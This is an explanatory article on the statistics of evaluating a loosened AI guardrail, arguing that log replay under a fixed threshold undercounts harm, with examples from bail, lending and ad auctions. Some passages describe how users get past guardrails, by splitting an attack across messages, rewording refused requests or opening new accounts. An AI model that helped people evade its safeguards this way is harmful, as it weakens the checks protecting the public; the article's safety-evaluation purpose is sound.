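# Why replaying logs underestimates the risks of loosening an AI guardrail

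## What is a log replay, and why is it used to judge a looser guardrail?

Log replay means applying a changed rule to records of past traffic to estimate what the rule would do. Companies that run AI assistants use it when they consider relaxing a guardrail, which is a rule or classifier that blocks, reroutes or refuses some requests to an AI system or some of its answers. A team runs the looser rule over the last few weeks of logs and counts the harm it would have let through.

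The count is usually too low because the logs date from when a stricter rule was in force. They contain no outcomes for the requests that rule blocked, and nothing from people who did not bother to ask. The size of the error depends on how the team does the replay and how the stricter rule worked.

### How a guardrail works

A typical guardrail has a classifier and a threshold. The classifier, usually a smaller AI system than the one it protects, gives a request or an answer a risk score. If the score is below the threshold, the request goes through. Otherwise, the system blocks the request or hands it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a guardrail for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. When a classifier detects a potentially harmful cybersecurity task, the user gets a notice and the request goes to the less capable Claude Opus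 4.8 instead of Fable.

In the current version, Fable 5.2, the fallback depends on the subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, requests about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests go to Opus 5, while attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar design for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, in which automated monitors route high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which has weaker hacking skills. For customers who build on OpenAI's models, its *Cybersecurity checks* also describes thresholds on accumulated activity, so a user or a whole organisation can temporarily lose access after enough suspicious traffic.

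The company chooses the threshold, and one way to do so is to fix the rate of refusals in advance. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the thresholds of several Anthropic classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Their final system works in two stages. A probe, a simple formula that reads the model's internal activity, scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier that needs more compute. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In December 2025 the team tested the system in a shadow run, which computes a rule's decisions on live traffic without enforcing them. The system flagged 0.05% of queries.

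### Why teams want to loosen one

A guardrail can block a harmless request, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative. If the classifier stays the same, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

Anthropic deliberately tilts that trade-off towards false positives. It sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this zone the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four classes, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. It acknowledged that it blocks a large fraction of the low-risk requests in between, including scans of publicly accessible systems.

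At launch these safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic, but an average like that can hide much higher rates for particular users. An earlier generation of the company's classifiers refused only 0.38% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) found that they wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and 1.5% of those in the easier MMLU. Security professionals also reported false alarms from Fable 5. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained that it rejected even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post, SC Media reported. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that merely asking for secure code triggered its safeguards.

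Developers also face commercial pressure to loosen guardrails. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

### An invented assistant

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a day. A classifier gives each one a risk score between 0 and 1, and the guardrail blocks every request that scores 0.5 or more. The company recorded its logs under this old rule. After complaints about false positives, the team proposes a new rule that would block only scores of 0.7 or more. The newly allowed band is the set of requests that the old rule blocks and the new rule would allow.

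| Risk score | Requests a day | Old rule | New rule | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 980,000 | allows | allows | 0.01% |
| From 0.5 to just under 0.7 (newly allowed band) | 12,000 | blocks | allows | unknown |
| 0.7 and above | 8,000 | blocks | blocks | unknown |

A request counts as harmful if answering it would help someone do the damage the guardrail is meant to prevent. The team gets the 0.01% figure from abuse reports and its own reviews of answered requests, and it works out to 98 harmful requests answered a day. The new rule would cut blocked requests from 20,000 a day to 8,000. The team needs to know how far above 98 the number of harmful requests answered each day would rise.

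Real changes often involve more than moving a threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a biology update in which the company rewrote the classifier's instructions and retrained it, which changes the scores themselves. There is still a newly allowed band, but a pair of thresholds can't define it.

### Why replay appeals

Replay tests a new rule without exposing anyone to it, whereas trying the rule on real users could cause real harm. It is also easy to do, because the logs often already exist. Anthropic, for example, keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. Outside AI safety, replay is a routine product feature. Alibaba Cloud's "policy replay" runs an updated policy on historical requests and compares its decisions with the original ones.

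The comparison measures changes in decisions very well. The team in the example can say with confidence that the new rule would have allowed 12,000 more of yesterday's requests. Harm is harder to measure, because a changed decision may be a mistake or a correction. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which presents a monitoring system for AI agents, notes that disagreements between a trial rule and the active rule in shadow runs are not estimates of false-positive or false-negative rates. Those rates require cases with known labels or samples that somebody has judged independently.

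*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) includes a replay of the kind a team might use to decide whether to loosen a guardrail. It covered 150,454 production inputs over two days and compared a filter on both requests and answers with a looser filter on answers alone. With the looser filter, the false-positive rate fell from 0.1183% to 0.0931%, a relative drop of 21%. The rate of harmful responses rose from 0.0785% to 0.0798%, a relative increase of 1.7%. That increase amounts to about two responses in the whole sample, too few to support a firm estimate, even though the tradeoff looks very favorable. The harm labels also came from an automatic grader, because privacy rules prevented people from reading the conversations.

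### Four calculations with one name

The word "replay" covers at least four procedures, and on the same logs they can produce very different figures.

The simplest method is to count the harms already in the log. When a merchant drafts a rule for Radar, the fraud-prevention product of the payments company Stripe, the software finds past payments that match the rule and reports how many were disputed, refunded or successful. This helps the merchant judge a rule that would block more payments, because many of the matching payments went through and the merchant has seen how they turned out. For a rule that would allow more, Stripe cautions that merchants have "no way of knowing" which blocked charges would have been fraudulent, and it advises them to review the list themselves. The invented assistant never answered a request in the newly allowed band, so counting logged harms gives an added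 harm of zero. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data like this, where outcomes are recorded only for cases that an earlier decision let through.

A team that notices the harm rate for blocked requests is missing may use the rate for allowed traffic instead. That rate is 0.01%, so allowing 12,000 more requests a day should add 1.2 harmful ones, raising the daily total from 98 to 99.2. This assumes that a request that scored 0.6 is no more dangerous than one that scored 0.1. If that were true, the score would not help predict harm in this range, and the company would have had no reason to block these requests. The objection is somewhat weaker if the company chose a wide safety margin, since it would expect most of the requests blocked by that margin to be harmless. Even then, their harm rate could still be higher than 0.01%.

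Regeneration produces the answers missing from the log. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, developed the procedure at OpenAI to forecast how a new model would behave. They took a uniform sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. AI graders with fixed instructions then labelled the replies for 20 known kinds, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After release, the team ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast's accuracy.

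Their work concerned a change of model, but a guardrail team can adapt it. The team would switch off the old rule, have the assistant answer the 12,000 requests in a closed test environment, and grade the replies. This gives evidence about the band itself, unlike a count of logged harms or a borrowed rate. However, the test covers only one reply per request and misses very rare harms. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a limit of about one in 200,000 messages in the company's experiments. A harm rate of 0.01% is well above that limit, but a catastrophic misuse that occurs once in ten million conversations is far below it.

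Simulation replaces the user as well. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested customer-support agents for the bank Nubank on artificial customers. A language model plays a customer with a persona and a goal and responds to the agent's messages, while synthetic results replace those from the bank's internal systems. This is replay only in a loose sense, because past conversations help configure the customers but are not the test cases. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the team screened 29 configurations of one agent in more than 16,000 conversations.

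The simulated customers talked more than real ones. Only 22% of the simulated conversations had 50 or fewer words from the customer, compared with 89% of the real ones. The simulator still correctly identified the best and worst of four earlier versions of an agent, though it reversed the middle two. Ranking versions of a support agent is much easier than estimating the rate of a rare harm, and Nubank used the simulator to choose candidates for live tests, not to replace those tests.

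### What old traffic leaves out

Whichever calculation a team picks, it uses traffic recorded under the old rule. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this problem for work queues: "Historical replay also preserves historical selection." Its examples include requests users never submitted because the old system was slow, and work the system rejected before it reached the queue. The same selection leaves three gaps in a guardrail's logs.

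The logs contain no outcomes for requests that only the looser guardrail would allow, because the assistant never answered them. Regenerating the responses can supply the missing answers, but not what users would have done with them.

The old rule also had no randomness. If it had let through a random 1% of requests in the band, the company would have 120 outcomes a day from which to estimate the rest. Because the threshold is fixed, a request that scores 0.6 never gets through, so another month of logs adds more blocked requests but no outcomes for requests in the band.

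Users may also change their behaviour when the rule is loosened. Even a complete record of the band would cover only the people who sent requests under the old rule. A biologist who gave up after repeated refusals may come back, and so may an attacker who had moved to another product. OpenAI regards this kind of shift as a major concern for its own method, especially if users adapt to what a new model can do. The invented assistant's 12,000 requests a day were measured under the old rule, and the new rule may change both their number and their content.

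## Why do logs say so little about requests the old rule blocked?

The old rule blocked requests because they looked risky, so the outcomes missing from a guardrail's logs aren't a random sample. Medicine has the same problem, called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. If only patients whom doctors choose for a definitive test get a firm diagnosis, a study of those patients can give a wrong picture of everyone else. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found this problem, known as selective labels, in fields including child welfare, hiring, policing, financial auditing and social media moderation.

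### Bail judges and the contraction method

The term "selective labels" comes from Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues' *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which uses bail as an example. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Only a released defendant can fail to return to court, so the records contain that outcome only for released defendants. The researchers wanted to know whether an algorithm could make these decisions better than judges, but they could check its predictions against the records only for defendants whom judges had released.

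Their solution, called contraction, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. They tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The same five researchers applied the idea to New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), using records of 758,027 defendants from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 73.6% of defendants in the sample, so the outcomes of the other 26.4% were missing. Within a given courthouse and month, which judge heard a case was nearly random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

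Suppose 1,000 defendants come before the most lenient fifth of judges, who release 829 of them. The next most lenient fifth would release 763. Contraction starts from the 829, whose outcomes are all on record, so the researchers never have to guess how a jailed person would have behaved. They rank the 829 by the algorithm's predicted risk and treat the riskiest 66 as jailed, which leaves 763. They then count how many of those 763 failed to appear in court and compare that with the same count for the 763 that the second group of judges released.

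The second group of judges had 9.9% fewer failures to appear than the most lenient group, but the algorithm would have had 20.1% fewer while jailing the same number of people. It could have matched the judges' 9.9% by jailing 28 more people per 1,000 than the most lenient group, rather than the 66 more that the judges jailed.

However, contraction can only remove people from the released group. It can't show what would happen if judges released 90% of defendants, because no group of judges in the study released that many. The method needs judges at each level of leniency, which Mathioudakis calls a major drawback in *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels*.

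A guardrail with one fixed threshold is like a court with a single judge. The new rule is more lenient than the old one, so it would allow requests whose outcomes the log doesn't contain. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that having several decision-makers helps because a case with no outcome label under one might have had a label under another. A company would have that advantage only if it had applied different thresholds to similar users.

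### Why a stricter rule is easier to replay

As a graduate student, the statistician Alexander D'Amour advised a company that made very small loans and wanted an algorithm to help its loan officers. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), he recalls that the algorithm was easy to evaluate when it would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, because the repayment data showed whether the borrower defaulted. When the algorithm would have approved a loan that the officer refused, there was no repayment data to check.

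The invented assistant has the same asymmetry. Suppose 60 of the 98 harmful requests it answers each day are among the 30,000 that score from 0.3 to just under 0.5. If the team tightened the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, the assistant would block those 60 and still answer the other 38. The team can estimate this without guessing at missing outcomes, because the assistant already answered every request that the stricter rule would allow. The estimate assumes that users wouldn't reword their requests to get past the stricter rule.

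If the team loosens the threshold to 0.7, the new rule allows 12,000 requests a day that have no outcomes. D'Amour gives a formula for how much this leaves unknown. Let D = 1 mean that the current rule blocks a case and A = 0 mean that the proposed rule would allow it. Let ℓ be the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless case, relative to a cost of 1 for wrongly allowing a harmful one. Without further assumptions, the gap between the best and worst possible results for the proposed rule, compared with the current one, is:

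(1 + ℓ) × Pr(D = 1, A = 0)

If the team cares only about harm, ℓ is 0 and the gap equals the share of traffic in the newly allowed band. For the assistant, that's 12,000 of 1,000,000 requests, or 1.2%. The daily total of harmful requests answered could be anywhere from 98, if the whole band is harmless, to 12,098, if it's all harmful. Collecting more logs under the old rule wouldn't narrow this range.

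To get a narrower range, a team has to assume something about the blocked cases. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a policy that would release some people whom judges had jailed. They assumed those people would fail to appear in court at the same rate as released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the policy could reduce failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people. They then tried the harshest assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear if released. The reduction shrank to 58.3% of the original estimate.

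It held up that well because most of the benefit came from jailing high-risk people whom the judges had released, and the records showed how those people behaved. Logs don't offer the same help when a guardrail is loosened, because all the added harm comes from requests with no recorded outcomes.

### What lenders learned about rejected applicants

Lenders have spent decades trying to fill the same gap by estimating whether the people they turned down would have repaid, which they call reject inference. They usually infer this from the applicants they accepted. Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind this approach in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions, according to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026). The hardest case is when rejection depended on something that affects repayment but isn't in the data. The estimate then rests entirely on expert judgement,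 and nobody can test whether it's right, according to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020).

*How Costly is Noise?* (2021) filled in some of the missing outcomes by using credit reports, which show whether people refused one loan repay others. More than 90% of applicants in the sample had at least one loan product on their report. Rejected applicants had higher default rates across these products than approved applicants. A default on a different loan is only a proxy, but the result suggests that a lender who assumed rejected applicants were as safe as approved ones would expect too few defaults.

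*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) assumed that bad loans would be more common among rejected applications than accepted ones, and argued that this holds if the scoring model does better than random. Its data came from the German lender Kreditech, which had accepted 39,579 applications and rejected 18,047. By the same reasoning, if a guardrail does better than random, harmful requests should be more common among those it blocks than among those it allows.

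### From 98 to 338

The estimate for the invented assistant depends almost entirely on what the team assumes about the 12,000 requests in the band.

| Assumption about the band | Added harmful requests a day | New daily total |
|---|---|---|
| No harm, because the log contains none | 0 | 98 |
| Same rate as all allowed traffic (0.01%) | 1.2 | 99.2 |
| Same rate as requests scoring from 0.3 to just under 0.5 (0.2%) | 24 | 122 |
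| 2% harmful | 240 | 338 |
| All harmful | 12,000 | 12,098 |

If the true rate is 2%, the new rule would more than triple the harm, while the two simplest calculations would predict almost no change. But 11,760 of the 12,000 blocked requests would be false positives. Users would be right to complain that nearly all of the guardrail's blocks are unwarranted, and a safety team would also be right to worry about lifting it. Even a harm rate of 0.82% in the band would double the daily total.

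The estimate of 99 ignores the cases without labels. According to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Johnson, 2018), a set of slides for a reading group, this is justified only if the chance of having a label doesn't depend on any characteristic of the case, recorded or not. A guardrail violates this condition because it is designed to block requests based on their characteristics.

Estimating the harm rate from requests just below the threshold is more sensible, since their scores are the most similar. But the rate may keep rising with the score, and the log can't show whether it does. In the example, the rate is 0.004% for scores below 0.3 and 0.2% for scores between 0.3 and 0.5, a fiftyfold increase. If it stayed at 0.2% in the band, the new rule would add 24 harmful requests a day, whereas another fiftyfold increase would take it to 10% and add 1,200.

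### Why the band differs from allowed traffic

Blocked and allowed requests obviously differ in score, but they may also differ in ways the log doesn't show. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary group of young defendants. Suppose judges know that a certain gang tattoo is a strong sign of risk, and never release anyone who has it. The tattoo isn't in the data. An analyst who assumes that jailed young people would behave like released ones will underestimate the harm from releasing everyone, because the failure rate comes only from people without the tattoo.

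Because a guardrail is software, the company may be able to avoid this problem by looking up what went into each decision, but only if it kept all the inputs. Some guardrails use the model's internal activity, the contents of files and search results, or an account's earlier behaviour, while a log might keep only the text of the user's message.

Suppose 1,000 users a day ask for help scanning a network. The classifier allows 900 of these requests and blocks 100 that came with an attached list of another company's addresses. If the log left out attachments, all 1,000 requests would look alike. If one of the 900 allowed requests was harmful, a rate of 0.11%, we would estimate about 0.1 harmful requests among the 100 blocked ones, when the real number might be 20.

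*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range for certain measures of error when a decision-maker may have known more than the records show. A single estimate requires assuming that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case had some chance of getting a label. A fixed threshold violates the second assumption, however good the log is, because the requests it blocks have no chance of getting a label. This also limits importance weighting.

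In the bail study, hidden facts mattered little. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on the people released by the most lenient judges, and its predictions closely matched how people released by stricter judges behaved. But judges are inconsistent in a way that software isn't. They released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%, so the records had plenty of outcomes even for people who looked dangerous.

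A model can also look accurate on labelled cases while being wrong about the rest. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) studied 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decided which referrals to investigate, and only investigated cases had a recorded outcome. In one experiment, the researchers altered the data so that workers dismissed every case they had any real doubt about and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated cases did badly on the dismissed ones, but this showed only when the test included them. With the original data the difference was small, probably because workers had dismissed few cases with high confidence.

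The researchers dealt with this by trusting the experts and labelling a kind of case as safe if workers almost always dismissed it. Doing the same for a guardrail would mean labelling everything it always blocks as harmful. That would give the worst-case total of 12,098, and it makes little sense for a guardrail with a wide safety margin.

### What else is missing from an AI log

Nobody records what people do with a chatbot's answers the way courts record missed hearings and lenders record missed payments. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* notes that in cryptocurrency trading, a system can still look up the later price of a token it rejected. AI logs also have several other gaps.

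One thing missing from the logs of blocked requests is the model's answer. A dangerous request does no harm if the model refuses it or answers it incorrectly, and a vague request can produce an unexpectedly dangerous answer. Regenerating the answers can only partly fill this gap.

A block can also end a conversation early. Suppose an attacker splits a task into eight messages and the guardrail blocks the third. The attacker never writes messages four to eight, and the third may look harmless by itself. A replay that judges each message separately would count one harmful request at most, even if the full conversation would have produced a working attack.

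Bans remove even more requests from the log. Suppose a company suspends an account after five blocked requests, and the new rule would allow three of the five that got a user suspended. Under the new rule, that user would have only two blocks and would keep the account. Their later requests would be new traffic even if their behaviour stayed the same, because the old log has nothing from them after the account was closed.

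When users leave on their own, the log looks the same whether they were harmless or not. When a user rewords a request, the log records both attempts, but they look unrelated unless the team links them by account.

Finally, much of the harm happens offline. Someone might get instructions from the assistant and use them months later, when the company may have already deleted the conversation. This can hide harm from allowed requests too. If the team's reports and reviews catch only half of the harmful requests that the assistant answers, the real number is 196 a day instead of 98.

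A team can still learn something about the blocked requests from other requests the same people sent. Suppose accounts with a request in the band get other, harmful requests through 20 times as often as the remaining accounts do. That would be a good reason to reject the 0.01% estimate, though it wouldn't give the correct rate for the band.

### When replay overstates harm

A team that reads the blocked requests and counts every harmful one can end up with too high a number.

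Suppose it does this, finds the 240 harmful requests in the band, and adds them to the 98 to predict a total of 338. But the 240 may come from 24 people who each tried ten times. Under the new rule, each would get an answer on the first attempt and have no reason to send the other nine. If harm is measured by how many people get the help they wanted, the increase would be 24.

Suppose that 12 of those 24 people already succeed under the old rule by rewording their requests. Their successes are among the 98 harmful requests that the assistant answers today. The looser rule would save them some effort but add no harm, so the total would rise by only 12, to 110. If all 24 already succeeded, the total would stay at 98, and the crude method of counting only logged harms would give the right answer.

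The statistical framework that D'Amour reviews rules out both complications by assumption. It treats the result of refusing a case as already known, which is reasonable for lending because a loan that was never made can't default. It also assumes that a decision about one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. Neither assumption suits a chatbot, because its users can try again within seconds.

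Replay can overstate harm for other reasons too. When a guardrail reroutes requests, the user still gets an answer from a weaker model, so loosening it adds only the harm that comes from the stronger model's extra help. The stronger model may also refuse some of the harmful requests without any guardrail. Labelling errors can also inflate the count of harmful requests, because most of the band is harmless. A reviewer who wrongly marks 3% of the 11,760 harmless requests as harmful would add about 353 false cases, more than the 240 real ones.

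Ten attempts to get the same piece of code are only one attempted harm, but ten requests for different parts of an attack could each make the attack more dangerous. To tell these apart, the team has to read each person's requests together and check whether a later one got the answer that the guardrail had blocked. Even then, someone who opens a new account for each attempt will look like several people, and the team won't be able to use the log to connect their eventual success to the earlier blocks.

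## How far can importance weighting correct the estimate?

Off-policy evaluation uses the logs of one decision rule to estimate how another would perform. Its standard tool is importance weighting, which weights each logged case by the new rule's probability of taking the logged action divided by the old rule's. This works well if the old rule sometimes randomly allowed the requests that the new rule would always allow. A guardrail with a fixed threshold never allows requests at random, so a team must rely on assumptions about how harm changes with the risk score.

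### Weighting a random 1%

Suppose the invented assistant had let through a random 1% of requests in the newly allowed band for 30 days, and reviewers had checked each one for harm. The band gets 12,000 requests a day, so the assistant would have answered 3,600 of them over that period. If 2% of the band is harmful, about 72 of those answered requests would be too. Each one counts as 100 requests, because the old rule allowed only one in 100. That makes 7,200 harmful requests in 30 days, or 240 a day, and brings the new daily total to 338.

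The general formula is the inverse-propensity estimator. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, write it as:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here n is the number of logged requests, and xᵢ is the information available to the rule about request i. The logged action, aᵢ, is either "allow" or "block". The outcome, rᵢ, is 1 if the assistant answered a harmful request and 0 otherwise. π₀ is the old rule's probability of taking the logged action, and π is the new rule's. For a guardrail that lets through 1% of the band, the fraction in brackets takes only three values.

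| Request | Logged action | Chance under old rule | Chance under new rule | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.5 | allow | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| In the band | allow | 1% | 100% | 100 |
| In the band | block | 99% | 0% | 0 |
| Score 0.7 or above | block | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The estimate is right on average because each harmful request in the band counts, on average, as exactly one. Suppose a request's propensity is p. With probability p, the old rule lets it through and it adds 1/p to the count. Otherwise it adds nothing. Its average contribution is therefore p × (1/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = 1. This holds for any p above zero, even if p differs between requests. The team doesn't need a theory of what makes requests harmful, but it must know each propensity. The method also requires overlap, which means the old rule had some chance of taking any action the new rule would take.

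An estimate from a single month could still be some way from the average, because the number of harmful requests let through would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 8.4. Multiplying that by 100 and dividing by 30 days gives a standard error of about 28 a day, so a 95% interval would run from about 185 to 295. The interval is wide, but it easily excludes the estimates of 0 and 1.2 that the simplest replays gave for the same band.

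Weighting doesn't remove labelling errors, because each harmless request that a reviewer wrongly marks as harmful also counts 100 times.

### What makes the estimate noisy

A cautious team might let through fewer of the requests that worry it most. Suppose 6,000 requests a day score from 0.5 to 0.6 and another 6,000 score from 0.6 to 0.7, and the team allows 1.9% of the lower half and 0.1% of the upper half. It still lets through 120 a day in total. If 1% of requests in the lower half and 3% in the upper half are harmful, three quarters of the harmful requests are in the upper half. A month produces only 180 answered requests there, about five of them harmful, each with a weight of 1,000, so the standard error rises from 28 to 78.

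Statisticians often summarise this loss with the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 684, so the 3,600 unevenly weighted requests are roughly as informative as 684 equally weighted ones. The formula ignores which requests turned out to be harmful, so in this case it understates the loss.

Clipping reduces the noise by limiting large weights. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou et al., 2013), a study of search advertising, discarded every case whose weight exceeded a limit and found that the fifth-largest weight worked well as the limit. When outcomes can't be negative, discarding cases can only lower the estimate, by at most the share of the new rule's traffic that those cases represent times the largest possible outcome.

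With a limit of 100, the cautious team would discard the upper half of the band. Its estimate of the added harm would be a stable 60 a day, with a standard error of about 10, but the true figure could be up to 6,000 higher. Clipping suits guardrails poorly because the requests with the largest weights are the ones the team was most afraid to let through.

Bottou and colleagues report the uncertainty from a small sample separately from the uncertainty from discarded cases. Collecting more data in the same way reduces the first, but the second shrinks only if the team changes what it randomises.

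Self-normalised weights correct for chance variation in how many requests the lottery lets through. Suppose the 1% lottery lets through 3,800 requests instead of 3,600, and 76 of them are harmful. The basic estimator gives 253 harmful requests a day, because it treats the extra requests as extra traffic. Dividing by the sum of the weights within the band, instead of by the number of requests that arrived, brings the estimate back to 240. This method introduces a small bias in small samples.

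The doubly robust estimator starts with a model's prediction for every request, then uses the weighted cases to correct it. Suppose a model predicts 150 harmful requests a day in the band. That implies 45 harmful requests among the 3,600 let through, but reviewers find 72. The 27 extra cases, each weighted by 100 and spread over 30 days, add 90 a day, which gives 240 again. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the propensities or the model is right.

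A model that predicts harm well leaves smaller errors for the weights to magnify, but the benefit is limited when harms are rare. Even if a model could identify the tenth of requests in the band that accounted for 90% of the band's harm, the standard error would fall only from 28 to about 26. In that tenth, 18% of requests would be harmful, and the model still couldn't distinguish them from the rest.

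### Random thresholds in search advertising

Bottou and colleagues tested reweighting on real thresholds in Bing, Microsoft's search engine. An ad had to reach a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear in a prominent position instead of the sidebar. They wanted to know how higher or lower reserves would have affected clicks, revenue and the number of prominent ads.

For each results page in the experiment, the system multiplied the reserves by a random multiplier. The multipliers averaged 1, and 95% of them fell between 0.52 and 1.74. The team collected 22 million pages over five weeks. To estimate the effect of lower reserves, it gave more weight to pages with low multipliers. For an 18% cut, a page with a multiplier of 0.6 counts about 2.2 times, and a page with a multiplier of 1.3 counts about 0.4 times.

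The team checked its estimates against a second group of pages, which it ran over the same five weeks with reserves about 18% lower. The estimates closely matched the measured results. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent ads compared with the unmodified system, but clicks and revenue didn't differ significantly.

The researchers then noticed that many different multipliers would have produced the same set of ads, and that users respond to the ads they see regardless of the reserve. They therefore weighted by the probability of showing those ads instead of the probability of drawing the exact multiplier, which gave accurate estimates over a wider range of reserves. The same idea could apply to a guardrail that draws a random threshold for each request. The propensity would then be the probability of drawing a threshold high enough to allow that request.

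The ad experiment shows that reweighting old traffic can predict the effect of a real change in thresholds, but it was an easier problem than loosening a guardrail. Its weights were mostly close to 1, its outcomes were common, and an unnecessary ad does little damage. Uncertainty grew sharply for reserves outside the range the team had tried, and the researchers noted that some advertising rules aren't worth exploring because they attract fraud. They also limited their question to what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", since reweighting old traffic can't capture changed behaviour.

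### Why a fixed threshold defeats the method

The assistant's real old rule did not randomize, so its propensity to answer any request in the band is zero, and a harmful request there adds nothing to the estimate.

Sachdeva and colleagues proved how large the resulting error is. They call an action unsupported if the old rule never took it in a given situation. The bias of the inverse-propensity estimator equals the expected outcome on the unsupported actions, with a minus sign:

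bias = −E[ Σ π(a | x) × δ(x, a) ], summed over unsupported actions a

Here δ(x, a) is the average outcome of action a in situation x. For the assistant, the only unsupported action the new rule would take is allowing a request in the band, so the bias is −240 a day. The estimator returns 98, the same as counting the harm already in the log.

Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, derive the same downward bias for ranked lists of products or videos. The bias arises because the estimator counts the outcome of every unsupported choice as zero. This assumption is pessimistic for a shop estimating revenue, which may miss a good change as a result, but it is the most optimistic one a safety team could make when estimating harm.

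The usual refinements don't help. Clipping the weights reduces variance, but the error here is bias. Self-normalising over all traffic divides by the 988,000 requests a day on which the two rules agree, which raises the estimate from 98 to 99.2. Applying the harm rate of allowed traffic to the requests on which the rules disagree gives the same total. Bottou and colleagues warn that normalising gives wrong results when the old rule left some situations poorly explored.

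The doubly robust estimator returns the model's prediction for the band, 150 a day in the earlier example, because there are no cases to correct it. Tamano (2025) explains in *DOLCE* that the estimator's bias depends on the model's error on the unsupported actions. We can't tell how large that error is from a model trained on allowed traffic.

More data can't solve the problem either. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) designed tests that approve a new threshold only if the data show, at a chosen confidence level, that it improves on the current one. They assume that every case had some chance of each action, and write that without this assumption such tests are impossible "even with an infinite amount of data".

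The error gets worse if a team uses the estimate to choose a threshold. Every looser threshold would appear to cause 98 harmful answers a day while blocking fewer harmless requests, so removing the guardrail would look best. Sachdeva and colleagues proved that picking the rule with the best estimated score can go badly wrong even with unlimited data. The loss can be as large as the range of outcomes times the largest share of unsupported actions among the candidate rules.

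"Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support" tests three remedies for actions that the old rule never took, which therefore have no logged outcomes. A team can ban these actions, predict their outcomes with a model, or consider only new rules that rarely take them. The third remedy worked particularly well in the paper's experiments. For a guardrail, the first remedy means never loosening the threshold, and the third means moving it only slightly.

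### What bounds can establish

Without randomization, a team can still calculate a range for the estimate. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use importance weighting for the situations with overlap and, for the rest, find the lowest and highest values consistent with a stated assumption.

For the assistant, the first part is 98. Without further assumptions, the second part can be anywhere from 0 to 12,000, the same range as in D'Amour's formula. Khan and colleagues narrow such ranges by assuming a limit on how fast the average outcome can change between similar cases.

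Suppose the logs show the harm rate rising steadily from almost zero at a score of 0.3 to 0.4% just below 0.5, consistent with the 0.2% average for these scores, and that scores in the band are evenly spread. The range of estimates for added harm then depends on how steeply the team thinks the rate could change.

| Largest change in the harm rate for each 0.1 of score | Lowest added harm a day | Highest added harm a day |
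|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points, the slope just below the threshold | 24 | 72 |
| 1 percentage point | 5 | 168 |
| 3 percentage points | 2 | 408 |
| No limit | 0 | 12,000 |

The true figure of 240 falls outside the first two ranges. A team that took its limit from the slope below the threshold would get a precise but badly wrong answer. Khan and colleagues recommend varying the limit to see how much the conclusion changes. They also stress that choosing what counts as "similar" requires knowledge of the subject. Two requests with nearly equal risk scores might concern different dangers.

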